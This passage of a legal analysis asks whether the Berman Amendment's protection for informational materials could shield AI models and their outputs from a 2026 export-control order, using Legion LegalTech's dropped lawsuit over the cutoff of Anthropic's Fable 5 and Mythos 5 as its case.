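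ECRA has no general equivalent of the Berman Amendment, largely because of how the export statutes developed. The earlier export statute lapsed more than once, and each time presidents used IEEPA to keep the EAR in force, which let exporters try to use the Berman Amendment against the EAR. Karn's lawyers cited it in the second round of *Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, after Commerce had taken over encryption licensing. In 2018 ECRA gave the EAR their own permanent basis, so BIS no longer needed IEEPA. Congress carried the amendment's protection over only into section 4817 of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies.

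The EAR's exclusion for published items protects some of the same material, but BIS can narrow that exclusion, whereas only Congress can change the Berman Amendment.

Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. One problem with this argument is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had relied on ECRA, not IEEPA. Section 4817, one of the two grounds in his letter, offers a way around this problem. But the other ground, section 744.22 of the EAR, does not protect informational materials, so the government could have fallen back on it.

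Legion would also have had to show that a model counts as informational material. Its best precedent was a 2020 ruling on the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA. Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, blocked a ban on new downloads of the app, partly because the ban would probably restrict informational materials indirectly. Legion could have argued that cutting off a model also cuts off the documents it writes.

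The government had two replies. First, the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions under IEEPA, has long read the Berman Amendment as protecting only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. A model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The weights do exist, but they look less like information to anyone who opens the file, and Legion never received them. Second, the amendment excludes items that the old export statute controlled for national security reasons. The government could claim that frontier models fall under this exclusion, although Congress has since replaced that statute and a court would have to decide what the exclusion now covers.

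The order also affected people gathering information about the models. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). BIS could avoid repeating this by exempting allied testers from any future license requirement.

Legion dropped its suit before any judge ruled on its theory. If BIS based a testing license on a new list entry rather than section 4817, a developer could not use the Berman Amendment and would have to rely on the First Amendment.
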